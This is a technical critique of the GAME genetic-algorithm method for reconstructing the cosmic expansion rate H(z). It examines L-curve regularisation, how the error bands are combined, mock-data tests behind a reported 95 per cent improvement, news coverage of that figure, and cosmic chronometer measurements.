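The L-curve comes from the study of inverse problems, such as sharpening a blurred image, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. The usual remedy is to penalise answers that are too large or too rough, which requires choosing how strong the penalty should be. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, suggested using the strength at the curve's point of greatest curvature. This point lies between the arm of the L where most of the error comes from smoothing too much and the arm where most of it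 comes from noise.

The rule often works well. In *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems*, Hansen compares it with generalised cross-validation, which is based on how well a fit predicts data left out of it. When the errors were independent, cross-validation usually chose a very good λ but sometimes failed, while the L-curve was reliable but smoothed slightly too much. When the errors were correlated, cross-validation consistently smoothed far too little and the L-curve did better. This is a reason to use the L-curve in cosmology, where some measurements of H(z) share part of their errors.

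But Martin Hanke showed in 1996 that the rule fails when the true answer is very smooth, because such an answer can absorb a lot of noise before its size visibly increases. Hansen illustrates this with a problem in which the best λ was about 0.022 and the L-curve gave 0.000017. The penalty is proportional to λ², so it was more than a million times too weak. The best answer used the 4 smoothest components, but the corner of the L-curve came at 10.

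This failure matters for GAME because the standard model's H(z) is very smooth. If the L-curve makes λ too small, wiggly formulas keep too much weight and the slope is less reliable. The problem may be milder than in Hansen's example, which penalises the size of the answer, because GAME penalises the second derivative, which grows much sooner when ripples appear.

Also in 1996, Curtis Vogel found a different problem with the L-curve. As the number of data points grows, the λ it gives may not follow the best value. In Hansen's simulations, λ became too large, which made the answer too smooth, but even with 100,000 points it was only about twice the best value. GAME's data sets are far smaller, so this is less of a worry.

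*Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019), a survey of ways to choose such penalties, criticizes the L-curve, citing proofs that in several realistic cases the method does not converge to the right answer even as the noise vanishes or the data become unlimited. It also repeats Hanke's explanation that the corner seems to mark the least acceptable amount of smoothing, not the best amount, so choosing it leads to some overfitting. In *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, Kindermann and Raik (2019) replace the curvature with a simpler quantity and prove that their version converges under typical conditions.

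None of these results applies directly to GAME. In an ordinary inverse problem, every value of λ produces a new solution, and the L-curve is continuous. In GAME, each search minimises χ² alone and finishes before λ is used. Changing λ changes only the weights of existing formulas, and the L-curve is a handful of points. If every run has returned a wiggly formula, no choice of λ can produce a smooth one, although the average may still be smoother than the individual formulas. Including λR in the score during the search would avoid this, but the user would have to choose λ in advance or repeat all the runs for each value.

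Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris also tried averaging over λ instead of choosing one value. They report that the result agreed with the L-curve but took much longer to compute, so they kept the L-curve. The agreement is reassuring, because the failures above are all failures to find the right single value. But they give no figures for it, and there is more than one way to average over λ.

The worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose λ is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1 for each λ and then averaged, C has the largest weight, 0.55, and the slope is 95. If exp(−S/2) is instead added up over all values of λ and the weights are scaled only at the end, small values of λ dominate because S is lowest there. The weights are then 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, and the slope is 113, close to what χ² alone would give. The L-curve gave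 a slope of 89. Real ensembles have many more formulas and may be less sensitive to this choice, but a published comparison of the slopes would be better evidence than the word "consistent".

### The error band and how it changed

GAME's error band has two parts. The first is the measurement error δ, which comes from the path-integral calculation and which the program now applies to the averaged curve. The second is the spread between the runs, σ_ens. The program adds them in quadrature:

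σ_tot² = δ² + σ_ens².

If the measurement error is 8 and the spread is 6, the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10. Adding errors this way is correct when they are independent. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris argue that these are, because noise in the data is unrelated to the random choices of the search.

The two versions of the preprint calculate the spread differently. If f_j is the curve from run j and f is the averaged curve, the first version has

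σ_ens² = Σ W_j (f_j − f)²,

and the revised version has

σ_ens² = Σ W_j² (f_j − f)².

Since no weight exceeds 1, squaring the weights can only reduce the spread. With ten equally weighted runs, each W is 0.1 and each W² is 0.01, so the spread shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With 150 equally weighted runs, the factor would be about 12. In the worked example, the spread in the slope falls from 10.6 to 3.1.

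The first formula gives the typical distance between a single run and the average. It makes sense if one of the runs produced the right formula and each run's weight is the probability that it did, which is the usual view in model averaging. The second gives the uncertainty of the average itself, assuming that every run is the truth plus its own independent random error. These errors would cancel as the number of runs grows, so the average should have a narrower band than any single run.

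Different seeds produce some independent error, and the revised formula is right for that part. But the runs also share errors, because they all fit the same measurements. If the last data point happens to be too high, most of the formulas will bend upwards to meet it. The runs also use only a few building blocks between them, and running more seeds does not shrink a bias that comes from the grammar. The measurement error δ is meant to cover the noise in the data, but no term covers the error that arises when none of the grammars can easily produce the right shape.

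A calculation shows how the formulas perform when runs share part of their error. Suppose there are ten equally weighted runs, each with a typical error of 10, and a certain part of the error variance (the average squared error) is common to all of them:

| Common part of the variance | Actual error of the average | Spread, first version | Spread, revised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.2 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
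| Half | 7.4 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Nine tenths | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The revised formula gives an almost exactly right error estimate when the runs' errors are independent, but one that is much too small otherwise. The first version's estimate is far too large when the errors are independent and, by coincidence, about right when half the variance is shared. Both estimates are too small when almost all the error is shared, because runs that are wrong in the same way agree with each other.

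The code description in matteoperonaci's repository calls the spread a "systematic error" that measures how much the result depends on the model. Scientists normally use that term for errors that do not average away with repetition, which fits the first formula better than the revised one. A sensible compromise would be to square the weights when combining seeds within one grammar, where the independent part of the error is largest, and leave them unsquared for differences between grammars. Until someone tests this, the wider band from the first version is the safer guide to how far the reconstruction might be off.

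### The error on the slope

GAME calculates the slope's spread between runs in the same way, using the slope of each run. The slope's measurement error is still the derivative of the band's width, so it is zero wherever the width is constant.

Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris defend this rule by treating errors as small Gaussian fluctuations. The reasoning is sound for any one fluctuation, because if the true curve differs from the fitted one by some function, their slopes differ by the derivative of that function. But the band's width is the typical size of all the fluctuations the data allow, and its derivative does not generally give the typical error in the slope.

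Fitting a straight line shows the difference, because the correct slope error is known. For 20 evenly spaced measurements between x = 0 and x = 2, each with an error of 0.1, the slope error is 0.037 everywhere. The band around the line has a half-width of 0.022 in the middle, where it is narrowest, and 0.043 at the ends. Differentiating the half-width gives a slope error of 0.031 at the ends, 0.023 halfway between the ends and the middle, and zero in the middle.

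In these cases, if the half-width is one standard deviation at each point, its derivative equals the true slope error multiplied by the correlation between the errors in the curve's height and slope. A correlation is never larger than 1, so the rule can understate the slope's error but can't overstate it.

The rule is exact only if the two errors are perfectly correlated, for example if only the curve's overall scale is uncertain. But the overall scale of H(z) normally cancels out of w(z). Errors in the curve's shape do affect w, and the rule underestimates their effect.

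Where the band has a nearly constant width, almost all of the slope's error comes from the spread between runs. Changing W to W² then narrows the whole band, because measurement error contributes little to its width. A better method would be to repeat the searches on resampled data, as Nesseris and Shafieloo did in 2010, and measure how much the averaged slope varies. That would include the effect of data noise on the slope without assuming how errors at neighbouring points are related. For H(z), however, 100 resampled data sets would require 15,000 runs.

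The preprint is also inconsistent about the slope's measurement error. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris explain that this error is the derivative of δ, but their formula for the total error contains δ itself, probably because of a misprint. In the middle of the straight-line example, the printed formula would give a measurement error of 0.022 and the intended one would give zero, while the correct value is 0.037.

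## Tests on invented data, and where the 95 per cent comes from

Nobody knows the true slope of H(z), so real measurements cannot show which of two reconstructed slopes is more accurate. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris therefore tested GAME on mock data. They chose a curve, generated measurements from it with random errors, and checked how well GAME and the baseline method recovered the curve. They did this once with an arbitrary function, which produced the 95 per cent figure, and once with the standard model's expansion rate.

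### The arbitrary function

The function is

f(x) = 0.75 + (x − 0.25) exp(−0.1x²).

The test function has no physical meaning. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the range of the data, it rises from 0.50 to 1.92 while its slope falls from about 1 to 0.2. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris generated 20 measurements from it and ran the search 99 times. They then took two answers from the same 99 formulas. The baseline's answer is the formula with the lowest χ², and GAME's is a weighted average.

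They scored each answer by its distance from the true curve. At each point on a grid in x, the program divides the gap between the reconstruction and the truth by the error bar the method gives there, squares the result, and adds it to the score. A miss of two error bars at one grid point therefore adds 4. The sum looks like χ², but it compares the reconstruction with the true curve, not the data, so nobody can calculate it for real measurements.

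For the function itself, the baseline scored about 28 and GAME about 22, a drop of roughly 20 per cent. For the slope, the baseline scored about 4,783 and GAME about 221, a drop of 95 per cent.

The preprint plots the score as a running total as x increases, to show where the errors build up. Most of the baseline's error in the slope comes from the two ends of the range, near x = 0 and x = 2, where GAME's total stays low. Accuracy at the ends matters for w(0), the value of dark energy's equation of state today, which depends on the slope at one of them.

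The baseline's formula fitted the data better than the other 98 but still had a very poor slope. That is good evidence for the "derivative trap", however one expresses the improvement.

### The standard model's expansion rate

For the second test, Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris generated 15 values of H(z) from the standard model, with errors of 2 per cent times (1+z), or 4 per cent at z = 1 and 6 per cent at z = 2. If H0 is 70, the error at z = 1 is about 5 kilometres per second per megaparsec, roughly half the typical error in current direct measurements. The search used the same settings as for the real data, with 150 runs.

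The score for H(z) fell from 3.19 to 1.29, and the score for its slope fell from 233.54 to 26.47, a drop of 89 per cent. GAME then gave w(0) = −1.037 ± 0.051, which is 0.7 error bars from the true value of −1. With a matter density of 0.30, a w(0) of −1.037 means the slope of H(z) today is about 9 per cent too shallow.

The first version of the preprint presented this test as a forecast for "Stage IV" surveys, the generation that includes DESI and the Euclid space telescope. The revised version drops that description, which makes sense because 15 points with independent errors of a fixed size do not resemble any particular survey. The test is better evidence of how the method performs than of what it will find. A forecast would need the redshifts at which the survey will measure H(z), the errors that its measurements share, and some allowance for mistakes in calibration.

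For a cosmologist, 89 per cent is the more relevant of the two slope figures, because GAME is designed to reconstruct the H(z) curve.

### What the percentage means

Because the score squares every error, a percentage drop in the score is larger than the drop in the errors themselves. Taking the square root of the ratio between two scores gives the change in the typical (root-mean-square) error, measured in error bars:

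| Quantity | Baseline score | GAME score | Drop in score | Typical error shrinks by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test function | 28 | 22 | 20% | 1.1 |
| Slope of test function | 4,783 | 221 | 95% | 4.7 |
| H(z) | 3.19 | 1.29 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Slope of H(z) | 233.54 | 26.47 | 89% | 3.0 |

Measured in error bars, the typical error in the slope of the test function was 79 per cent smaller with GAME than with the baseline. The typical error in the function itself was only 11 per cent smaller, although its score improved by 20 per cent.

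Squaring also gives most of the weight to the worst parts of the curve. Suppose a slope is wrong by 10 error bars over a tenth of the range and by 1 error bar everywhere else. If a new method reduces the 10 to 2 and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, the score still falls by 88 per cent. Most of the baseline's error likewise came from the ends of the curve, so the 95 per cent does not mean that GAME's slope is five times better at a typical point.

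A score means little without the number of grid points. On a grid of 100 points, a score of 221 would correspond to a typical error of 1.5 error bars, which is slightly worse than the band implies. On a grid of 1,000 points, the typical error would be 0.5 error bars, and the band would be too wide. The percentages don't depend on the number of points, because a finer grid raises both scores by the same factor.

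### Which error band divides the baseline's error

Widening a method's error band also lowers its score, even if its curve doesn't move. Doubling the band's width cuts the score by 75 per cent. GAME's band includes a term for the spread between runs, which the baseline's band lacks, so the comparison depends on which band was used to calculate the baseline's score.

The preprint does not make clear whether the score uses the same error band for both methods. Its formula divides both methods' errors by σ_tot, the symbol for GAME's total band, which suggests that it does. But the captions in the revised version describe a separate band for the baseline, containing only the measurement error from the path-integral calculation of Nesseris and García-Bellido, and the caption for the scores refers simply to the "total uncertainty". The code description in matteoperonaci's repository lists the two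 parts of GAME's band but does not mention the score.

If both methods' errors are divided by GAME's band, the improvement is real, and 95 per cent may understate it. The band is widest at the ends of the range, where the runs disagree most, so dividing by it shrinks the baseline's worst errors more than its other errors.

If each method has its own band, some of the drop comes from the extra term. Suppose the two curves were equally accurate and had the same measurement error everywhere. A spread between runs of half the measurement error would then produce the 20 per cent drop for the test function. For H(z), the spread would have to be 1.2 times the measurement error. For the slopes, it would have to be 4.5 times the measurement error for the test function and 2.8 times for H(z).

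Even 4.5 is plausible near the ends, where the slopes of individual runs differ widely and GAME's rule for the slope's measurement error can give a very small number. But the band can't be the whole explanation, because the preprint's plots show the baseline's slope bending visibly away from the truth at both ends while GAME's stays closer. The 20 per cent for the function is harder to defend, since the two curves look nearly identical.

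The root-mean-square difference between the true and reconstructed slopes, in the function's own units, would remove the ambiguity because it depends only on the curves, not on the band. Anyone with the 99 formulas could calculate it in seconds.

The two versions of the preprint give different formulas for the spread between runs, and the later formula produces a narrower band. That should raise GAME's score, but all four scores for the test function are the same in both versions, as is an error bar on w(0) from part of the real data. Either the program always used the later formula and the revision corrected a misprint, in which case the scores and error bars already include the narrower band, or the published numbers were calculated with the earlier formula, which is no longer in the preprint.

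### Whether the error bars are the right size

If an error band is correct, the root-mean-square distance between the reconstruction and the truth, measured in error bars, is about one. This should hold for both a function and its slope, so their scores on the same grid should be similar.

GAME's score for the slope is 10 times its score for the function in the first test and 21 times in the second. Measured in error bars, the slope is 3 to 4.5 times as far from the truth as the function is. Either the slope's band is too narrow, the function's band is too wide, or both. Chance could account for part of the difference, because each test uses a single set of random errors and the errors at neighbouring points are not independent. But we would expect the slope's band to be too narrow, because GAME calculates it by taking the derivative of the function's band, which can understate the slope's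 error.

The result for w(0) supports the same conclusion. An ordinary fit to the same kind of data gives a rough idea of how precise the answer could be. If the 15 points lie at equal intervals from z = 0 to z = 2, the true matter density of 0.30 is known, and w does not change with time, a fit that adjusts only w and H0 would measure w with an error of about 0.10. Placing all the points below z = 1 would reduce the error only slightly, to about 0.085.

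GAME does not assume that w is constant, yet its error on w(0) is 0.051, about half that of a fit that does. Dropping an assumption should normally make an answer less certain. The grammar and the roughness penalty supply some information by favouring gentle curves, but it would be surprising if they supplied more than the assumption of a constant w does.

One possible explanation is that the calculation treats H0 as known exactly. With H0 fixed, the error of the ordinary fit falls to 0.047, close to GAME's figure. But GAME takes H0 from the same curve as everything else, so its error bar should include the error in H0. Another possible explanation is the rule for the slope's error. Either way, it is safer to read the result as −1.04 ± 0.1 until someone checks the error bar by repeating the test.

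### One set of random errors

The comparison is fair in one important respect, since both methods start from the same formulas. Neither can gain from a luckier search, so the difference between them comes entirely from how they use those formulas.

The baseline may be slightly worse than what cosmologists did in practice, though. Adding runs can only lower the best χ², so choosing from 99 formulas gives the baseline more chances to fit noise than choosing from five. Someone who stopped after a handful of runs might have got a better slope.

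The more serious limitation is that Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris report no average over many sets of random errors, and a single example can't show what is typical. The baseline's slope depends on which formula has the lowest χ². With different noise, that might have been a smooth formula, and the two methods would then have given almost the same slope. The baseline might also have done even worse than 4,783. Nothing suggests that the published example is unusually favourable.

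Seikel and Clarkson (2013), in *Optimising Gaussian processes for reconstructing dark energy dynamics from supernovae*, ran into this difficulty. A Gaussian process is an alternative way to reconstruct a curve. It assumes that values at nearby points are similar, and a few settings control how smooth the curve should be. Seikel and Clarkson compared using the most likely settings with averaging over all of them, on two mock data sets from the standard model. In one, averaging gave a w(z) that stayed close to −1 up to about z = 1, while the most likely settings gave a less stable curve. In the other, averaging produced a spurious rise in w, and the most likely settings did better. Someone who tested only one data set could have drawn a confident conclusion opposite to the one the other data set supported.

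They also point out that the better method may not give the reconstruction closest to the truth. A correct 68 per cent band should miss the truth about a third of the time, so if the true curve always lies well inside a method's band, the method's error bars are too large.

The GAME paper uses 500 mock data sets for each of five histories of dark energy. Each data set contains 546 supernovae, with the scatter expected from the Dark Energy Survey. The survey expected about 4,000 supernovae, but the paper uses fewer to save computing time. It then counts how often the true w(z) falls inside the 68 and 95 per cent bands.

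The result depended on the covariance function, which sets how strongly the process ties nearby points together. For the standard model, of the four functions tested, the one that most strongly favours smooth curves gave bands that were too narrow, the two that favour them least gave bands that were too wide, and the other was about right. Smoothness assumptions can therefore make a method overconfident even when the true curve is smooth, which is a reason to run the same check on GAME's roughness penalty.

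Computing time is the obstacle to repeating these tests many times. Repeating GAME's first test 500 times would take 49,500 runs of the search, and repeating the second 500 times would take 75,000. Fifty repetitions of the first test, or about 5,000 runs, would be enough to show whether 95 per cent is typical and give a rough idea of whether the slope's band is too narrow. The median improvement would be better to report than the average, which a few very inaccurate baseline slopes could dominate.

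Another useful comparison, which needs no new runs, would separate the effects of GAME's two changes, averaging the formulas and penalising rough ones. Scoring an average with weights from χ² alone would show how much the averaging contributes, and scoring the single formula at the elbow of the L-curve would show how much the penalty contributes. If that formula did nearly as well as the full average, cosmologists could use a one-line formula instead of the average.

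These tests also don't compare GAME with methods other than genetic algorithms. Peronaci's slides list a comparison with Gaussian processes among the next steps. Beating the lowest-χ² formula shows that GAME improves on earlier genetic algorithms, but not that a genetic algorithm is the best method.

### Both true curves were smooth

A roughness penalty helps when the true function is smooth, but can make the reconstruction worse otherwise. Neither test could show this harm, because the test function bends gently in one direction over almost the whole range and the standard model's H(z) is just as simple.

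The larger gap, for a method meant to test the standard model, is that the true w was −1 in every test. A working method must recover that value, and GAME did, but a method that always returned something close to −1 would also pass. No test measured how often GAME would detect a real departure from −1.

The five histories that Seikel and Clarkson used would make a good test. Their formulas give these values:

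| History | w at z = 0 | w at z = 0.5 | w at z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Smooth" | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| "Peak" | −1.00 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| "Bumpy" | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.86 |
| "Noisy" | −0.99 | −0.56 | −0.99 |

Seikel and Clarkson chose these models to find out which features a method can detect, not as realistic theories. In all four alternatives, w today is within 0.05 of −1, so a measurement of w(0) could not distinguish any of them from the standard model, even if GAME's error of 0.051 is correct. But in three of them dark energy behaves very differently at z = 0.5, so a test of GAME's power to detect changing dark energy would have to cover the whole curve w(z).

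The "peak" history shows what the roughness penalty might do. Its dark energy density rises by about 65 per cent between z = 0.2 and z = 0.8 and is otherwise nearly constant. With H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30, this raises H(z) up to 9 per cent above the standard model. The resulting bend gives H(z) a roughness of about 8,900, four times the standard model's 2,200.

Suppose someone measured this universe at 15 evenly spaced points, with the same errors as in GAME's second test. The standard model's curve, with its height free to adjust, would fit the data worse than the true curve by about 12 in χ² on average, which is fairly strong evidence against it. But GAME ranks formulas by χ² + λR, and the roughness R of the true curve is higher by about 6,700. With λ = 0.0005, the penalty would reduce the true curve's advantage by about 3, leaving it with much more weight than the standard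 curve. The penalty would cancel the advantage entirely if λ were 0.002, and GAME would then give the two curves about equal weight.

Whether GAME could find the peak therefore depends on the λ chosen with the L-curve, and on whether any run produces a formula with such a bend, which the grammar does not make easy. The result would probably be a curve that is smoother than the truth but fits better than the standard model, with a low, broad rise in w where the true one is high and narrow.

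GAME might still detect a gradual change in dark energy, the kind most theories predict, because such a change would add little roughness. The natural first test would be a mock universe with a slowly changing w, which would only require generating the 15 points from a different curve.

### The news coverage

According to the Live Science headline, the new algorithms are 95 per cent better at showing how the universe changes. The article attributes the 20 per cent figure to "reconstructing a test function" and then gives 95 per cent as the figure for derivatives, so a careful reader can work out that both come from the same invented function. Someone who reads only the headline would naturally assume that the algorithms had been applied to observations of the universe.

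Peronaci's slides put both percentages under the title "generic test function". Live Science calls both figures an "improvement in accuracy", a phrase the preprint uses to describe the slope. The preprint ties both percentages to a score it defines as a sum of squares, which the article leaves out. In everyday English, "95% better" suggests nearly twice as good, but the typical error shrank by a factor of 4.7. The headline applies the number to the wrong thing, and on the everyday reading it also understates the result for the test function.

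No such percentage exists for the real universe. GAME's early results from real data do agree with the standard model, as Live Science says, but that agreement measures accuracy only if the model is true, which is what the method is supposed to test.

The article also equates the expansion rate with the Hubble constant, which is only its value today. If the expansion rate were constant, it would have no slope for the 95 per cent figure to refer to.

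The comparison with blurry binoculars and a sharp lens is misleading in a subtler way, because a better lens collects information that the old one missed. GAME uses the same measurements as the baseline but keeps more of what the search found in them. Its slope is steadier because it no longer depends on the quirks of a single formula, but the measurements are as noisy as before.

The Live Science article ends by saying that new data from DESI should make GAME more competitive at telling cosmological models apart. This closely follows the abstract of the paper's first version, which based the claim on the test with 15 invented data points. That test had only one model to find, and the revised version no longer calls it a forecast.

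## What GAME finds from cosmic chronometers

The first real data GAME uses come from cosmic chronometers, old galaxies whose ages show how much time passed between two redshifts. GAME reconstructs an expansion rate that agrees with the standard model and gives a present-day equation of state of w(0) = −0.963 ± 0.133. The agreement holds up, but the measurements look too imprecise to justify such a small error bar on w(0).

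### Turning ages into expansion rates

The most massive galaxies without new stars formed very early, mostly before z = 2, and within about 300 million years, according to the studies that Moresco, Jimenez and colleagues (2020), in *Setting the Stage for Cosmic Chronometers. II*, draw on. Since then their stars have simply aged. If we see two groups of such galaxies at slightly different redshifts, the difference between their ages is the time that passed between those redshifts, and

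H(z) = −(1/(1+z)) dz/dt.

The minus sign is there because redshift falls as time passes. In the standard model with H0 = 70, for example, about 710 million years pass between z = 0.55 and z = 0.45. An astronomer who measures that age difference gets H = 92 at z = 0.5, while one who measures 640 million years gets 102.

An error that adds the same number of years to every age cancels in the difference, but one that makes every age 10 per cent too high also makes the difference 10 per cent too high, and H comes out 9 per cent too low. The formula assumes nothing about dark energy, but it does assume that the universe is the same everywhere on large scales. Favale, Gómez-Valent and Migliaccio (2023) point out in *Cosmic chronometers to calibrate the ladders and measure the curvature* that it also requires ordinary physics and general relativity to hold near the stars.

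Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris chose cosmic chronometers because these give H(z) directly, so only one derivative has to be taken, compared with two for supernova distances. But H(z) is itself calculated from a derivative, the change in redshift with age, which the astronomers who dated the galaxies had already estimated. This is partly why the error bars on H(z) are large.

Finding suitable galaxies takes some care. In *A new measurement of the expansion history of the Universe at z=1.26*, Tomasetti, Moresco and colleagues (2023) started with 234 galaxies that looked inactive and used only 39. The largest cut removed galaxies with a clear emission line from ionised oxygen, a sign of young stars. They also dropped 23 galaxies below z = 1.07 because one age-sensitive feature of their spectra was unexpectedly weak, and they could not explain why.

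The more massive galaxies in this sample were about 800 million years older than the less massive ones. At z = 1.26, that age difference corresponds to a redshift gap of about 0.26. Comparing more massive galaxies at one redshift with less massive ones at another could therefore ruin the measurement.

### The 33 measurements

GAME uses 33 values of H(z). Of these, 32 come from a table by Favale and colleagues and run from z = 0.07 to z = 1.965. The other, 135 ± 65 at z = 1.26, comes from Tomasetti and colleagues. Fifteen of the values in the table come from papers that Moresco led between 2012 and 2016, and eight from a 2005 paper by Simon, Verde and Jimenez. Only eight of the 33 values lie above z = 1.

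The most precise value is 78.0 ± 6.2, at z = 0.179, an error of 8 per cent. The least precise is 97 ± 62, at z = 0.48. The median error is 17 per cent. Changing w from −1 to −0.9 changes H at z = 1 by only 2.6 per cent, so no single point can constrain dark energy much.

The standard model with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30 fits these 33 points suspiciously well, with a χ² of 11.8. If the error bars were correct and independent, the true curve would have a χ² of about 33, and a value this low would occur only about 3 times in 10,000. The points scatter much less than their error bars suggest. Errors shared by several points would reduce the scatter by moving those points together, but the error bars are probably also too large.

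Such loose data allow very different slopes. The best straight line through the points, H = 64.7 + 60.4z, has a χ² of 13.3, only 1.5 higher than the standard model's. With a matter density of 0.295, it gives w(0) = −0.54. A polynomial grammar can easily produce this line, which has zero roughness.

### Errors in the ages

Astronomers can't see the individual stars in these galaxies, so they compare a galaxy's spectrum with a stellar population model, which predicts the combined light of stars of a given age and composition. One approach fits the whole spectrum. Another uses the 4000 ångström break, a step in the spectrum that grows as the stars age. In this second approach, H is proportional to A, the rate at which the break grows with age, and A comes from the model.

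Moresco and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by creating artificial measurements with one model and analysing them with another. They combined their results with earlier estimates of the effects of young stars and of the history of star formation:

| Source of error | Effect on H(z) |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of stellar population model, leaving out the most discordant one | About 4.5% |
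| Choice of stellar library (the reference spectra of single stars) | 6.6% on average |
| Assumed mix of stellar masses at birth | Under 0.5% |
| A 10% error in metallicity, the share of heavier elements | 9% |
| Assumed history of star formation | 2–3% |
| Remaining young stars, after careful selection | Under 0.5% |

The published measurements already accounted for metallicity and star formation history. Moresco and colleagues estimate that, with modern stellar libraries, the additional error is 5.4 per cent at z = 0.2 and falls to 2.3 per cent at z = 1.5.

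Critics have disputed the small figure for young stars. *Impact of young stellar components on quiescent galaxies* (2018) examined massive inactive galaxies beyond z = 2 and found that young stars supplied about a third of the light at 4000 ångströms. Young stars make a galaxy look younger than it is, and the paper concludes that they make the chronometer method "very inaccurate".

*Setting the Stage for Cosmic Chronometers. I* (2018) aimed to measure the same effect and give rules for choosing cleaner samples. One useful test compares two calcium absorption lines, H and K. The K line is usually deeper in old galaxies, but Tomasetti and colleagues cite work showing that the H line becomes deeper when young stars supply as little as 5 per cent of the light. A galaxy with a third of its light from young stars should easily fail this test. The critics' sample also lies at higher redshifts than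 the chronometers, although the critics expected significant contamination in every sample. The reply is convincing for galaxies that pass the test, but some of GAME's data predate it.

### The eight values from 2005

The values from Simon, Verde and Jimenez come from only 32 galaxies. Ahlström Kjerrgren and Mörtsell (2021) tried to derive them again in *On the use of galaxies as clocks and the universal expansion*. For the lowest redshift, they fitted a line to the ages of four galaxies and got the published value of H, 83. But the ages had errors of 12 per cent, which gave H an error of more than 100 per cent. The published error is 10 per cent, which would require ages accurate to about 1.2 per cent.

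Ahlström Kjerrgren and Mörtsell then analysed all 32 galaxies again, this time drawing random ages within the errors and fitting a line in each redshift bin. With eight bins, every value of H had an error of more than about 90 per cent. In a simulation with ideal galaxies, they needed about 70 in the lowest-redshift bin for a 20 per cent error and 280 for a 10 per cent error. The first two published values also appear to use some of the same galaxies, so their errors are not independent. They recommend against using any of the eight published values to test cosmological models.

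Verde replied to them that part of the 12 per cent is a systematic error that cancels in the difference between two ages. They doubted that enough of it could cancel, because an earlier study had dated many of the same galaxies with a different model, and the age differences between neighbouring galaxies changed by about 90 per cent between the two models.

The values support Verde's side to some extent. Against the standard model with H0 = 70 and a matter density of 0.30, the eight values have a χ² of 7.4, about what their published error bars predict. If their errors were 90 per cent and independent, the chance of all eight falling so close to the curve would be less than one in a million. The age differences were therefore probably much more accurate than 12 per cent errors on each age would allow. This doesn't establish that the error is exactly 10 per cent, and two values that share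 galaxies still provide only slightly more information than one.

This matters for GAME because four of the eight 2005 points lie beyond z = 1.2, where they carry 89 per cent of the statistical weight of the seven available measurements. Their values are 168 at z = 1.3, 177 at z = 1.43, 140 at z = 1.53 and 202 at z = 1.75. In the standard model, the expansion rate rises steadily through this range, so a formula that followed these points closely would need a sharp dip. Running GAME without the 2005 values would show how much the high-redshift slope depends on them.

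### What GAME recovers

The baseline formula and GAME's average both give an H(z) close to the standard model's, but their slopes differ more. The baseline's slope fluctuates, especially at high redshift, while GAME's is smoother and closer to the standard model's, with a slight oscillation above about z = 1.2. Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris attribute this oscillation to scatter in the less precise points, which is plausible given the four values above.

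The reason to trust the smoother curve comes from tests on simulated data, in which the true curve was smooth. Its closer match to the standard model is not by itself evidence that it is more accurate.

With DESI's matter density of 0.295, the first version of the preprint gave w(0) = −0.986 ± 0.132, and the revised version gives −0.963 ± 0.133. The change is about a sixth of the error bar and doesn't affect the conclusion, since both values are well within one error bar of −1. Peronaci still showed the first value in June 2026 and described the result as compatible with the standard model but with large uncertainties.

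GAME's error of 0.133 in w(0) corresponds to an error of about 32 per cent in the slope of H(z) today, and even this is probably too small. An ordinary fit to the same 33 points that treats them as independent, fixes the matter density, and adjusts only H0 and a constant w would have an error on w of about 0.55. This is four times GAME's error, although GAME lets w vary over time. Shrinking all the measurement errors to match the observed scatter would reduce the 0.55 only to about 0.33.

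If H0 is fixed too, the error of the ordinary fit falls to 0.13, almost exactly GAME's figure. As in the test with 15 invented points, this suggests that GAME's error on w(0) leaves out most of the uncertainty in H0. The error also looks too small because the data barely disfavor the straight line, whose w(0) of −0.54 is more than three of GAME's error bars from −0.963. Until someone repeats the searches on resampled data, a w(0) of −0.96 give or take about 0.5 is a fairer summary of these chronometer data.

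### Leaving out some of the points

In an appendix, Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris repeat the analysis on what they call a high-quality subset, which they say leaves out the least precise measurements. The slope of H(z) becomes smoother and follows the standard model more closely, and w(0) becomes −0.988 ± 0.101, again using DESI's matter density.

The printed rule instead removes points with H > H_mean + 2σ_H, so it selects on the value of H. If σ_H is the scatter of the 33 values, the limit is about 179, and the rule removes only the two highest-redshift points, 202 ± 40 and 186.5 ± 50.6. It keeps 97 ± 62 and 135 ± 65. Nine of the remaining points have larger percentage uncertainties than either of the two removed.

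The rule could be a misprint for a cut on the size of the error bars. Removing points whose error is more than two standard deviations above the average error would again drop just two points, 97 ± 62 and 135 ± 65. The published code may show which cut the program made.

Selecting on H is risky because H rises with redshift. A cut on high values removes the far end of the curve, and near the limit it removes points that noise has pushed up and keeps those it has pushed down. The bias should be small here, since the two removed points lie about 18 above and 18 below the standard model. But the reconstruction loses all its data beyond z = 1.53, so a smoother slope at high redshift is unsurprising.

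The smaller error bar is harder to accept. Removing measurements takes away information, so in the ordinary fit the error on w rises slightly, from 0.546 to 0.554, but GAME's error falls by almost a quarter. This is probably partly because GAME fits a smooth band for measurement error, which Peronaci, Martinelli and Nesseris say became narrower after the cut. Wide error bars at one end of the data can widen a smooth band everywhere, including at z = 0. The smaller error therefore does not make 0.101 a better measurement of dark energy.

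### Treating shared errors as independent

Many of the 33 values rely on the same stellar models, so a flaw in one model affects all the values that use it. *Is the Kaniadakis deformation of holographic dark energy detectable?* (2026) includes shared errors for the 15 values from Moresco's papers. These increase a point's total error by up to 46 per cent and produce correlations of up to 0.47 between points. *Magnetized strange quark matter in hypersurface-homogeneous f(R,T) cosmology* (2026) applies the shared errors to all 32 points in its data, which increases their total errors by up to 41 per cent.

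GAME treats all the points as independent. The error bars in the table by Favale and colleagues appear to include the systematic errors, so GAME probably has roughly the right total error for each point and omits only the correlations between the points' errors.

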